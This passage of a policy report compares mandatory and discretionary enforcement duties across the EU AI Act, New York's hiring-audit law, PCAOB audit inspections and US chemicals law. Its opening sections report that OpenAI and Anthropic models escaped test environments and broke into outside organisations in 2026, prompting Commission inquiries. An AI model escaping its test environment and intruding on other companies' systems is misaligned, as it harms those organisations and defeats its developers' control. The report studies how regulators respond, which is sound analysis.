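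The duty is also limited for now. Article 79 requires an authority to evaluate whether a system complies with the Act, but the July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, explains that the delay is 16 months, to December 2027, for a list of sensitive uses that includes education, employment and emergency triage, and 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. If an authority evaluated the triage software in early 2027, most of the relevant requirements would not yet apply, though it could still check for banned practices and enforce other product laws.

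Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline. The Act requires governments to give these authorities enough staff with AI expertise and to report to the Commission on the authorities' resources every two years, but no EU-wide count of those staff appears to be public. An authority with two AI specialists would have good reason to interpret "sufficient reason" strictly, since each evaluation would take up much of their time.

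### The first four months

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, days after two developers disclosed the kind of incident the Act's drafters had in mind.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached another company |
| 31 July | Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three outside organisations during testing |
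| 2 August | The Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine |
| Week of 24 August | The Commission sent its first requests for information |
| 9 October | The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control |
| By 14 October | The Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| By 24 November | The Commission had asked both companies for further details |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open within weeks |

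Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public, and that officials had not decided whether to follow up formally. On the same day, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office and a tool for whistleblowers, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

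The Commission took its first formal step just over three weeks after its powers began, sending information requests to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained that some developers did not receive one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

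In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in particular. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The power to compel an answer helped here because officials could demand more. By November, the questions included how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

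The next step was still undecided in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies.

So far the Commission has used its power, but slowly. It chose its mildest tool within weeks and used it repeatedly. After four months, however, it has not announced an evaluation of any model, and the panel has not publicly issued an alert. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and a successor in that time, so any finding about the July models will concern technology the company has already replaced.

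The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggests how long the rest might take. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, about four months after the duties for the largest platforms began, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. Christoph points out that the platform team had more staff and long experience of enforcing competition law. Before the AI Office's powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

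Politics may also slow the Commission down. The Next Web reported that President Trump had threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google in July under another law. If officials held back on AI for that reason, they would not have to say so. Outsiders can't tell why the reported follow-up concerns only OpenAI and Anthropic, when Borak also mentions hacking incidents at Meta. There may be a good reason, such as Meta's incidents being less serious, but the Act does not require the Commission to give one.

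In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three advocacy groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories asked the Commission to follow its questions with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to verify what developers report. This would address a weakness in requests for information, which rely on evidence supplied by the company under suspicion.

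### Whether the Act covers a laboratory test

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence under Article 2(8), regardless of whether a provision uses "may" or "shall". The article excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and Constantin reports that lawyers therefore doubt whether the Act applies to them at all.

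The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also cite its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which similarly treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. A company could reply that Article 55 sets out its duties for models it sells, and that a general duty cannot override an express exclusion.

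The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape in which a model breaks into another company's servers hardly fits that definition, even though the model has reached the real world.

The facts may matter more than either reading, because the exclusion applies only before a model goes on the market. It would give little protection if any of the models involved were already on sale. A company might also object that the breaches happened before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor precautions continued after that date.

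Dunya News reports that Virkkunen has insisted the existing law can deal with rogue systems (*EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this. If the court sided with the companies, a mandatory trigger would not have helped, because a duty to investigate breaches of the Act would not cover conduct outside it.

### Suing the Commission for doing nothing

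Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows an EU institution to be sued for failing to act when the treaties oblige it to. The applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not "defined its position" within two months, the applicant has another two months to sue.

This remedy rarely compels an investigation. The Commission can usually end the case by replying, since even a refusal defines its position. The applicant would then have to challenge the refusal, which is difficult when the law lets the Commission choose whether to act. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a banana trader wanted the Commission to bring France before the Court over its import rules. The judges dismissed the case because the Commission had discretion over whether to start such proceedings, and nobody could require it to take a particular position.

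Private applicants also generally have to show that the missing decision would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them directly and individually. A decision to investigate OpenAI would be addressed to OpenAI, which would not want to demand one. Member states and other EU institutions do not have to show this, but they would still need to identify a duty that the Commission had breached, and Articles 90 to 93 contain hardly any.

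Competition law shows what a complainant under the AI Act can expect. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), the EU's lower court held that the Commission could set priorities and did not have to investigate every complaint about anticompetitive conduct, but that it had to examine each complaint carefully and give reasons for rejecting it. Under the AI Act, only downstream providers, companies that build products on somebody else's model, have a formal right to complain to the Commission about that model's developer. They may comment before the Commission closes proceedings it opened on their complaint, but the procedural regulation gives them no such right if it opens none.

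Article 265 works much better against a missed deadline. An EU law on biocides, which include disinfectants and pesticides, required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones by 13 December 2013. It missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the General Court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. Even then, the Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017. In the Utah wilderness case, the American courts drew much the same distinction between a definite act with a date and a general duty to do a job well.

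Under the amended AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt" rules by 2 August 2027 on how some high-risk requirements fit with older product laws. A government could sue if the Commission missed that date, but it would have much less chance of forcing the Commission to evaluate a model.

### What happened under data protection law

Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required national authorities in the EU to handle complaints about misuse of personal data and to investigate them "to the extent appropriate". If an authority neither handles a complaint nor reports on its progress within three months, the complainant can go to court.

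The Court of Justice considered how far this duty goes in *Land Hessen* (C-768/21, 2024). An employee of a German savings bank had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without authorisation. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The bank reported the breach to Hesse's data protection authority but did not tell the customer. When he found out and complained, the authority took no action against the bank. He then asked a court to order the authority to act, preferably by fining the bank.

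The Court held that an authority does not have to use a corrective power every time it finds a breach. It may refrain when using one would not be appropriate, necessary or proportionate, for example because the organisation has already ended the breach and made sure it will not recur. The Court treated this as an exception, and national judges can check whether an authority was right to rely on it. A person who complains therefore has a right to a proper examination and an answer, but no general right to have a penalty imposed.

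The AI Act is stricter than the GDPR once an authority has found a breach, but it gives complainants much less at the start of the process. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a breach "shall" require corrective action, whereas the GDPR offers a list of powers to choose from. A court might still apply the reasoning of *Land Hessen*, since Article 79 requires only "appropriate" action and a company may have already fixed its system. When someone complains, the AI Act requires the authority to take the complaint into account, but does not itself set a deadline for a reply.

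The GDPR's duty has produced much activity but few fines. The campaign group noyb calculated in January 2025 that about 1.3 percent of cases before the authorities had ended in a fine. That figure understates what the authorities achieved, because many complaints are unfounded and many companies correct a mistake when the authority writes to them. The volume of complaints has also left the authorities too little time for investigations they wanted to start themselves, according to a 2024 report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights based on interviews with the authorities' staff. Such investigations often matter most for complicated technology, since people can complain only about harm they have noticed.

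## Two audit regimes: hiring software in New York and company accounts

Europe's data protection authorities are short of time because so many people complain to them. New York City receives very few complaints under Local Law 144, its law on hiring software, although it relies mainly on complaints to enforce it. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law does not require any city official to check that employers comply.

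For company accounts, by contrast, the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have their accounts audited and requires a supervisor to inspect the auditors on a fixed schedule.

### How an employer decides whether it is covered

The city postponed enforcement of Local Law 144 twice before setting it for 5 July 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York City Delays Enforcement Date for AEDT Law*. An audit under the law centres on the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people of one racial group or sex, divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

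American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 may keep using the tool, although it could still face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. The city's rules also leave much of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists open questions that include how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

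The largest gap is that the employer decides whether the duty applies. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool meets that definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. A company whose recruiters look at a score and then read the résumé can easily conclude that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell the city or record its reasons. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered" and notes that only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in the law's first six months.

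### What happened when outsiders checked

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check whether 391 employers had posted the documents the law requires, and record what the search would be like for a job applicant. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than one in twenty, and notices about the tools from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software, and others may have decided that their software fell outside the definition. An outsider can't distinguish either group from employers that ignored the law, and the researchers named their study after this problem. They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but employers with bad results also had a strong reason to decide that the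 law did not cover them.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The number was low partly because the city's 311 helpline often failed to pass complaints on. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

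The main problem would have remained even with better call routing, because applicants usually learn from the notice an employer is required to post that software has screened them. An employer that posts nothing is therefore the least likely to attract a complaint. The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, similarly said that the department had the most trouble finding violations where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

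The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may not be violations, because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. Still, such a wide gap suggests the department needed better reviewers or a better method as well as more complaints. If the city had only required the department to repeat its reviews every year, the department might have kept missing the same violations. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

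An employer has little financial reason to comply under these conditions. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so the total could become large, but only if somebody notices. Publishing an audit with poor ratios would give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) then required a study of how such tools affect employees. The study may help the city write better rules, but the law does not require the city to inspect anyone. By early December 2026, there was no public confirmation that the department had begun to look for violations more actively.

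### A supervisor that has to inspect

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Audit firms had previously reviewed one another, but the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, oversees the PCAOB.

The main duty is in the U.S. Code's *Inspections of registered public accounting firms*, under which the board "shall" inspect firms that audit listed companies. It must inspect a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 of these companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. There is little doubt about when the duty applies, because anyone can count a firm's clients. The board also knows which firms to inspect, because a firm must register with it before auditing a listed company.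 The board must report publicly on each inspection.

The same statute gives the board plenty of discretion once an inspection starts. The board chooses which audits to examine, and it opens an investigation or disciplines a firm only "if appropriate". Criticism of a firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. The board may also change the inspection schedule by rule if it finds that a different one would suit the public interest and the protection of investors.

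An inspection covers only a sample of a firm's work. In 2025, PCAOB inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), most of them chosen because they looked risky (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* says that an inspection is not designed to find every deficiency.

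Congress used "may" for auditors of brokers and dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Since 2010 the board has been allowed, but not required, to inspect these audits. It started an interim programme that reports combined results without naming individual audit firms. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Fast-Tracks Inspection Plan for Broker-Dealers* (2026) reported in May that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, hoped to have a permanent programme by early 2027, more than 16 years after Congress granted the power.

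So the board used its optional power, though in a weaker form. It reviewed 103 broker-dealer audits by 61 firms in 2025 (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits*, 2026) and found faults in 66 percent of the audits it selected (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). That rate shouldn't be blamed on the word "may", since brokerages and their auditors differ from listed companies and theirs in many other ways.

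A duty to inspect was also not enough where the board was denied access. For years China refused to let it inspect auditors there, although Chinese companies were selling shares in New York. Congress responded in 2020 with another mandatory trigger. If the board determines that a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting a company's auditor, and this continues for two years (originally three), the SEC "shall" ban trading in the company's shares. China agreed to give access in August 2022, and that December the board announced that it had inspected firms in mainland China and Hong Kong with full access for the first time. The threat of a ban very likely helped, because the SEC could not waive it and Chinese companies had a great deal to lose.

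### Whether inspection makes audits better

Researchers can't easily compare inspected American auditors with uninspected ones, because the Act covers every firm that audits listed companies. They have found several ways around this.

One approach is to compare auditors in countries that let the board inspect them with auditors in countries that do not. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, cite Lamoreaux's work as an example. Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States and found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The improvement appeared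 even in countries that had their own audit regulator.

*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) took another approach, using the timing of the first inspections to test whether investors trusted audited accounts more once inspections had begun. The board carried out limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003, began full inspections of large firms in 2004, and took three years to reach all the small ones. The study measured how far a share price moved in response to a given surprise in a company's earnings, on the theory that investors react more strongly to numbers they believe.

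For companies with large auditors, the response grew by almost 20 percent relative to foreign companies whose auditors the board had not yet inspected. A surprise that would once have moved a share price by 5 percent would now move it by almost 6. The response also grew among clients of small auditors. That result is in some ways more convincing, because the comparison is with small auditors still waiting for their first inspection, and few other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley took effect at the same time. Gipper and Leuz had prior ties to the board, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an adviser.

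In 2010 the board told inspectors to concentrate on audits of internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors out of a company's accounts. DeFond and Lennox used inspectors' written findings to calculate the share of each audit firm's inspected audits in which inspectors had criticised this work. They then tested whether the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions, which tell investors that a company's controls have a serious weakness. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

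Audit firms responded to criticism. When the deficiency rate rose from the 10th percentile to the 90th, the predicted chance that a client would receive an adverse opinion rose from 2.0 to 5.2 percent. The additional adverse opinions tended to go to companies whose accounts were misstated, so auditors were not just issuing them more freely to protect themselves. The journal version, DeFond and Lennox (2017), reached the same conclusion and also found that audit fees rose, as one would expect if firms were doing more work.

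Weaker evidence suggests that the frequency of inspections matters too. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (2016) found that among small and midsize firms, those inspected every year did more rigorous audits than those inspected every three years. But the firms inspected every year are those with more than 100 listed clients, and they differ from smaller firms in ways that could also explain this. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* found that companies benefited as well, raising additional outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets and increasing investment by 0.5 percent of assets after their auditor received a report with no deficiencies.

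These studies are good evidence that inspection improves audits. None compares a supervisor that must inspect with one that may choose whether to, so they support a duty to inspect only indirectly, by showing that the inspections it guarantees are useful.

### Box-ticking and deficiency rates

Auditors have long complained that inspections produce paperwork. In interviews that DeFond and Lennox cite, auditors argued that many findings reflect differences in professional judgment. Firms have claimed that some deficiencies are only failures to document work they had done. The board replies that inspectors accept other persuasive evidence that a firm did the work. The results on adverse opinions also count against the complaint, because better record-keeping alone would not lead auditors to find more weaknesses. Some of the extra work may still be useless, and the studies do not measure how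 much.

Auditors could also improve only the work they expect someone to check. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that teams put more effort into an audit when their own firm was due to inspect it. Teams that received a good rating then returned to their earlier level of effort, while teams that received a bad one worked harder on later audits of the same client. If auditors respond the same way to the board's inspections, a fixed schedule has lasting effects mainly on those who fail, and it helps if teams can't predict which audits inspectors will choose.

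A different objection is that auditors are still failing often after two decades of inspections. The board counts an audit as deficient if the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Among all the firms it inspected, 46 percent of the audits reviewed in 2023 were deficient, and 39 percent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Ho and Flook give the rates for the largest firms:

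| Year of inspection | Big Four | BDO | Grant Thornton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 86% | 54% |
| 2024 | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| 2025 | 8% | 34% | 33% |

These figures make the average audit look worse than it is, since inspectors deliberately look for risky ones. They are also hard to compare over time. The Big Four's rate was 12 percent in 2020 and had more than doubled by 2022, but either their audits may have become worse or inspectors may have become stricter. The steep fall in 2025 could likewise reflect better audits or more lenient inspectors.

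George Kramer, who worked in the board's legal office for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains all of that fall. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer puts the odds that the fall happened by chance at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17 percent. EY's rate fell furthest, from 28 to 5 percent in a year, and the firm credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

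Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's were all dated the same day. This might mean that some firms had contested their drafts. Kramer admits that this is speculation. The law keeps the drafts and any challenges confidential, so the public can't compare what inspectors first wrote with what the board published.

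### The board's position in 2026

The board's independence has been limited since *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), in which the U.S. Supreme Court left the board in place but struck down the rule that barred the SEC from removing its members without good cause. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the members, cut the budget and required a substantial reduction in staff, according to Kramer.

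The PCAOB's new chair, Logothetis, wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments to identify risky clients, which could lead them to review more individual audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* describes a shift in emphasis from single audits to the systems that produce them. Both ideas could make inspections more efficient, but relying on a firm's own view of its risks gives that firm some influence over where inspectors look.

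The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). However, it set up five specialist enforcement units in November (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

So far the duty to inspect has kept inspections going through all this. The inspectors reviewed about as many Big Four audits in 2025 as in 2024, and the reports came out, though several months later than the year before. A board that only had permission to inspect could have stopped quietly, but this board would have to change its schedule by a public rule or persuade Congress to change the law. The duty protects much less against lenient inspections, because the Act does not fix how severe a finding must be and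 lets the board revise a draft report after hearing from the firm.

### Binding the company and binding its supervisor

Local Law 144 and Sarbanes-Oxley both require an audit, but only Sarbanes-Oxley requires anyone to check the auditors. A legislature decides separately whether to require audits and whether to require checks on the auditors, and when companies have a strict duty, it can be easy to overlook that their supervisor has none. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have required the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers, but would not have required anyone to inspect the verifiers' work. Anthropic's policy similarly provides for outside reviewers, whom the company chooses with the Trust's approval, but does not provide for regular inspection of their reviews.

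The two cases can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the supervisor's duty to inspect. The PCAOB has inspected auditors since 2003, while New York began enforcing its law 20 years later, so some of the city's failures may be common to any new programme. The board oversees only auditors and had a budget of about $400 million for 2025, which it raises from listed companies and brokers. The city's department also licenses businesses, protects consumers and enforces rules on paid leave. If New York imposed a yearly duty to inspect without providing money for specialists, the department would probably repeat its review of the 32 companies.

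The two kinds of audit also differ in how settled their standards are. An inspector can compare a financial auditor's work with detailed professional standards for testing revenue or inventory. Bias auditors have a formula for the impact ratio but agree much less about what evidence to put into it. An inspector who had to review their work every year would first need an agreed way to tell a good audit from a bad one.

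## American chemicals law before and after review became compulsory

American chemicals law comes closer to a before-and-after test than the two audit regimes do, because the same agency has worked under both kinds of rule. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review chemicals already on the market. In 2016 Congress amended the Act to require such reviews.

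### Forty years of permission

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the original Act authorised reviews of existing chemicals but generally set no requirement, time frame or method for them. About 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when EPA began work in 1979, and the inventory had passed 82,000 by 2005. By then EPA had:

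- reviewed about 2 percent of the original 62,000
- issued rules requiring companies to test 185 chemicals
- restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, the last of them in 1990

One of the five was PCBs, a family of toxic industrial fluids that Congress itself had decided to ban in the 1976 Act. An earlier report, GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), counted nine controlled chemicals, probably because it included four new ones that EPA restricted in 1984. The total for existing chemicals was still five in 2013, according to GAO's testimony *Chemical Regulation*, and EPA added none before the law changed.

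### Why EPA restricted so few

The 1976 Act already required EPA to regulate a chemical if it found a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical presented an unreasonable risk. But EPA had no general obligation to look for such risks.

Even an agency eager to require testing would have struggled to do so. Before it could order tests, EPA had to show that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or reached people or the environment in large amounts. In practice, it often needed some evidence about a chemical before it could demand more. A single testing rule could take two to ten years. In 1998 EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in large volumes, and for 43 percent of them it found nothing on any of six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behaviour.

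Restricting a chemical was harder still. EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, and support its choice with substantial evidence. It spent ten years preparing a rule on asbestos and reviewed more than 100 health studies before banning almost all products containing asbestos in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). According to GAO, the court ruled that EPA should have worked through the costs and benefits of each option, starting with the least burdensome. EPA had not calculated the risks that would remain under intermediate measures because it believed that no level of exposure was safe.

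Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* says this defeat led EPA to give its power over existing chemicals a lower priority. EPA imposed no new restrictions for the next 25 years, which fits that account. But the defeat can't explain why EPA started slowly, restricting only five chemicals in the 15 years before the ruling.

Politics and habit probably also contributed. Rothschild (2024) cites political delays and the White House budget office's interference in the asbestos rule. GAO's 1994 report observed that EPA preferred to use other environmental laws, and the Act itself encouraged it to do so.

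EPA's record on new chemicals suggests that discretion alone was not the problem. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if EPA did nothing. EPA was free to do nothing, yet by 2005 its reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. Companies withdrew about 1,600 of these, sometimes for commercial reasons, but EPA also issued orders controlling more than 1,200. For each new chemical, EPA had a file and a deadline, and it could restrict a chemical that merely "may" be dangerous until the company supplied better data. It usually had none of these advantages with existing chemicals.

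The old Act also required EPA to make a decision in one narrow case. When an interagency committee designated a chemical for testing, EPA had to begin a testing rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. EPA negotiated voluntary agreements with companies instead, and in 1984 a federal court in New York held this unlawful. EPA then switched to agreements it believed it could enforce. By 2005 it had made them for about 60 chemicals and had formally decided not to test another 250, in some cases because it had already received the data.

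That duty arose only when the committee designated a chemical. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that the committee and EPA had together selected less than 1 percent of the inventory for testing, and that members' poor attendance may have left the committee without all the information it needed.

### What became compulsory in 2016

The 2016 amendments, known as the Lautenberg Act, required EPA to sort existing chemicals into high and low priority and to evaluate every high-priority chemical. EPA had to start with ten evaluations, have 20 more under way by the end of 2019, and begin at least one more each time it finished one. It has three years to complete an evaluation, or three and a half with an extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within one year and issue a final rule within two, although it can extend these deadlines by a total of up to two years.

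For new chemicals, Congress reversed the effect of EPA inaction. A company must now wait until EPA has made a finding about the chemical's risk and taken any action the finding requires.

GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) tracked the early deadlines, and EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA* gives the status of each chemical on 22 October 2026. Together they show how EPA has done:

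| Duty | Ordinary deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start the first 10 evaluations | December 2016 | On time |
| Start 20 more | December 2019 | On time |
| Finish the first 10 | June 2020, with extension | One on time, nine up to seven months late |
| Finish the next 20 | June 2023, with extension | None on time, ten finished so far |
| Propose a rule | One year after the evaluation | Eight proposed, all late; seven more chemicals overdue |
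| Issue the final rule | Two years after the evaluation | Five issued, 15 to 25 months late; three more overdue |
| Decide on a new chemical | 90 days | Typically met in under 10 percent of completed reviews, 2017–2022 |

In total, EPA had listed 38 chemicals for evaluation and finished 22, including two that manufacturers had asked it to evaluate. EPA should add a chemical to the queue each time it finishes one, but it had completed ten of the second group and added only five. The five rules do not include those under a separate part of the Act on chemicals that persist and build up in the environment.

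EPA has missed most of its deadlines but has still done far more than it did before review became compulsory. It issued five restrictions in 2024, as many as in the Act's first 40 years. The new rules are less secure than the old ones, however, because companies or trade groups have challenged all five in court.

### The same court, 35 years later

On 15 September 2026, in the first of those challenges to be decided, the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. The same court had rejected the asbestos ban. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the rule had banned 40 of 53 uses and put strict limits on the rest. The limit on workers' exposure over an eight-hour day was 2 parts per million in air, compared with 25 under the older workplace standard.

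The judges objected that EPA had found the chemical as a whole to be dangerous when it needed a finding for each use. They also found inadequate evidence for EPA's assumption that workers do not wear protective equipment. EPA had adopted both positions in 2021, when it reopened its first evaluations. Its officials told GAO that this work had delayed the rules but would make them harder to attack in court, though in this case it made the rule easier to attack.

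Congress had removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016 but kept the requirement of substantial evidence, which Bergeson describes as more rigorous than the usual standard for American agencies (*The East Fork Decision*, 2026). The court threw out the finding of unreasonable risk along with the rule. EPA now has to reconsider a chemical it began evaluating in 2016, and nobody has to obey the restrictions in the meantime.

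### What lawsuits over missed deadlines achieve

EPA's chemicals programme gives good evidence of how well court-ordered deadlines work, because the agency faces court-ordered and statutory deadlines at the same time.

After a court ruled in 2019 that EPA could not ignore asbestos already installed in buildings, the agency split its evaluation into two parts and began the second. A court-enforceable settlement in a separate case required EPA to finish the second part by 1 December 2024, and EPA published it in November.

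A larger settlement covers unfinished evaluations from the second group, for all of which EPA had published plans in August 2020. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the settlement obliged EPA to complete eleven evaluations in 2026. EPA finished one in the spring, and the other ten are due by 31 December. At the start of 2026, more than five years after the plans were published, none of the ten had reached a draft. EPA then published drafts for nine of them between April and September. The tenth chemical, a flame retardant, still had only a plan in late October.

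EPA has been much less punctual with its own forecasts. In its 2026 regulatory agenda, it predicted that it would issue three final rules and propose three others between July and September for chemicals it had already evaluated. Its October table shows none of them. One of the chemicals is HBCD, another flame retardant. EPA finished evaluating it in September 2020, so the proposed rule is now five years overdue.

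These comparisons suggest that the statutory deadline matters mainly because it gives somebody grounds to sue. Without a lawsuit, EPA has treated many of the dates as targets. Suing is slow, and the court's deadline for the ten evaluations falls three and a half years after the statutory one. A lawsuit can also pull staff away from other work. Beveridge & Diamond expect that EPA may put the court-ordered evaluations ahead of one that manufacturers of a silicone ingredient requested.

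An agency can sometimes respond to a lawsuit over a missed deadline by extending the deadline. EPA was required to propose a rule on installed asbestos by December 2025 but did not. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, a group for patients and families, sued in April 2026. Two months later, EPA cited its power to extend deadlines and announced a new date of June 2027 for the proposal.

Under the Act, delay has another consequence, which takes effect without a judge's involvement. While EPA is evaluating a chemical, states generally may not impose new restrictions on it. Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reports that states are now free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals because EPA missed a deadline. Chemical companies would usually rather follow one federal rule than many state ones, so they also have reason to complain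 about EPA's delay.

### Who bears the cost of a late review

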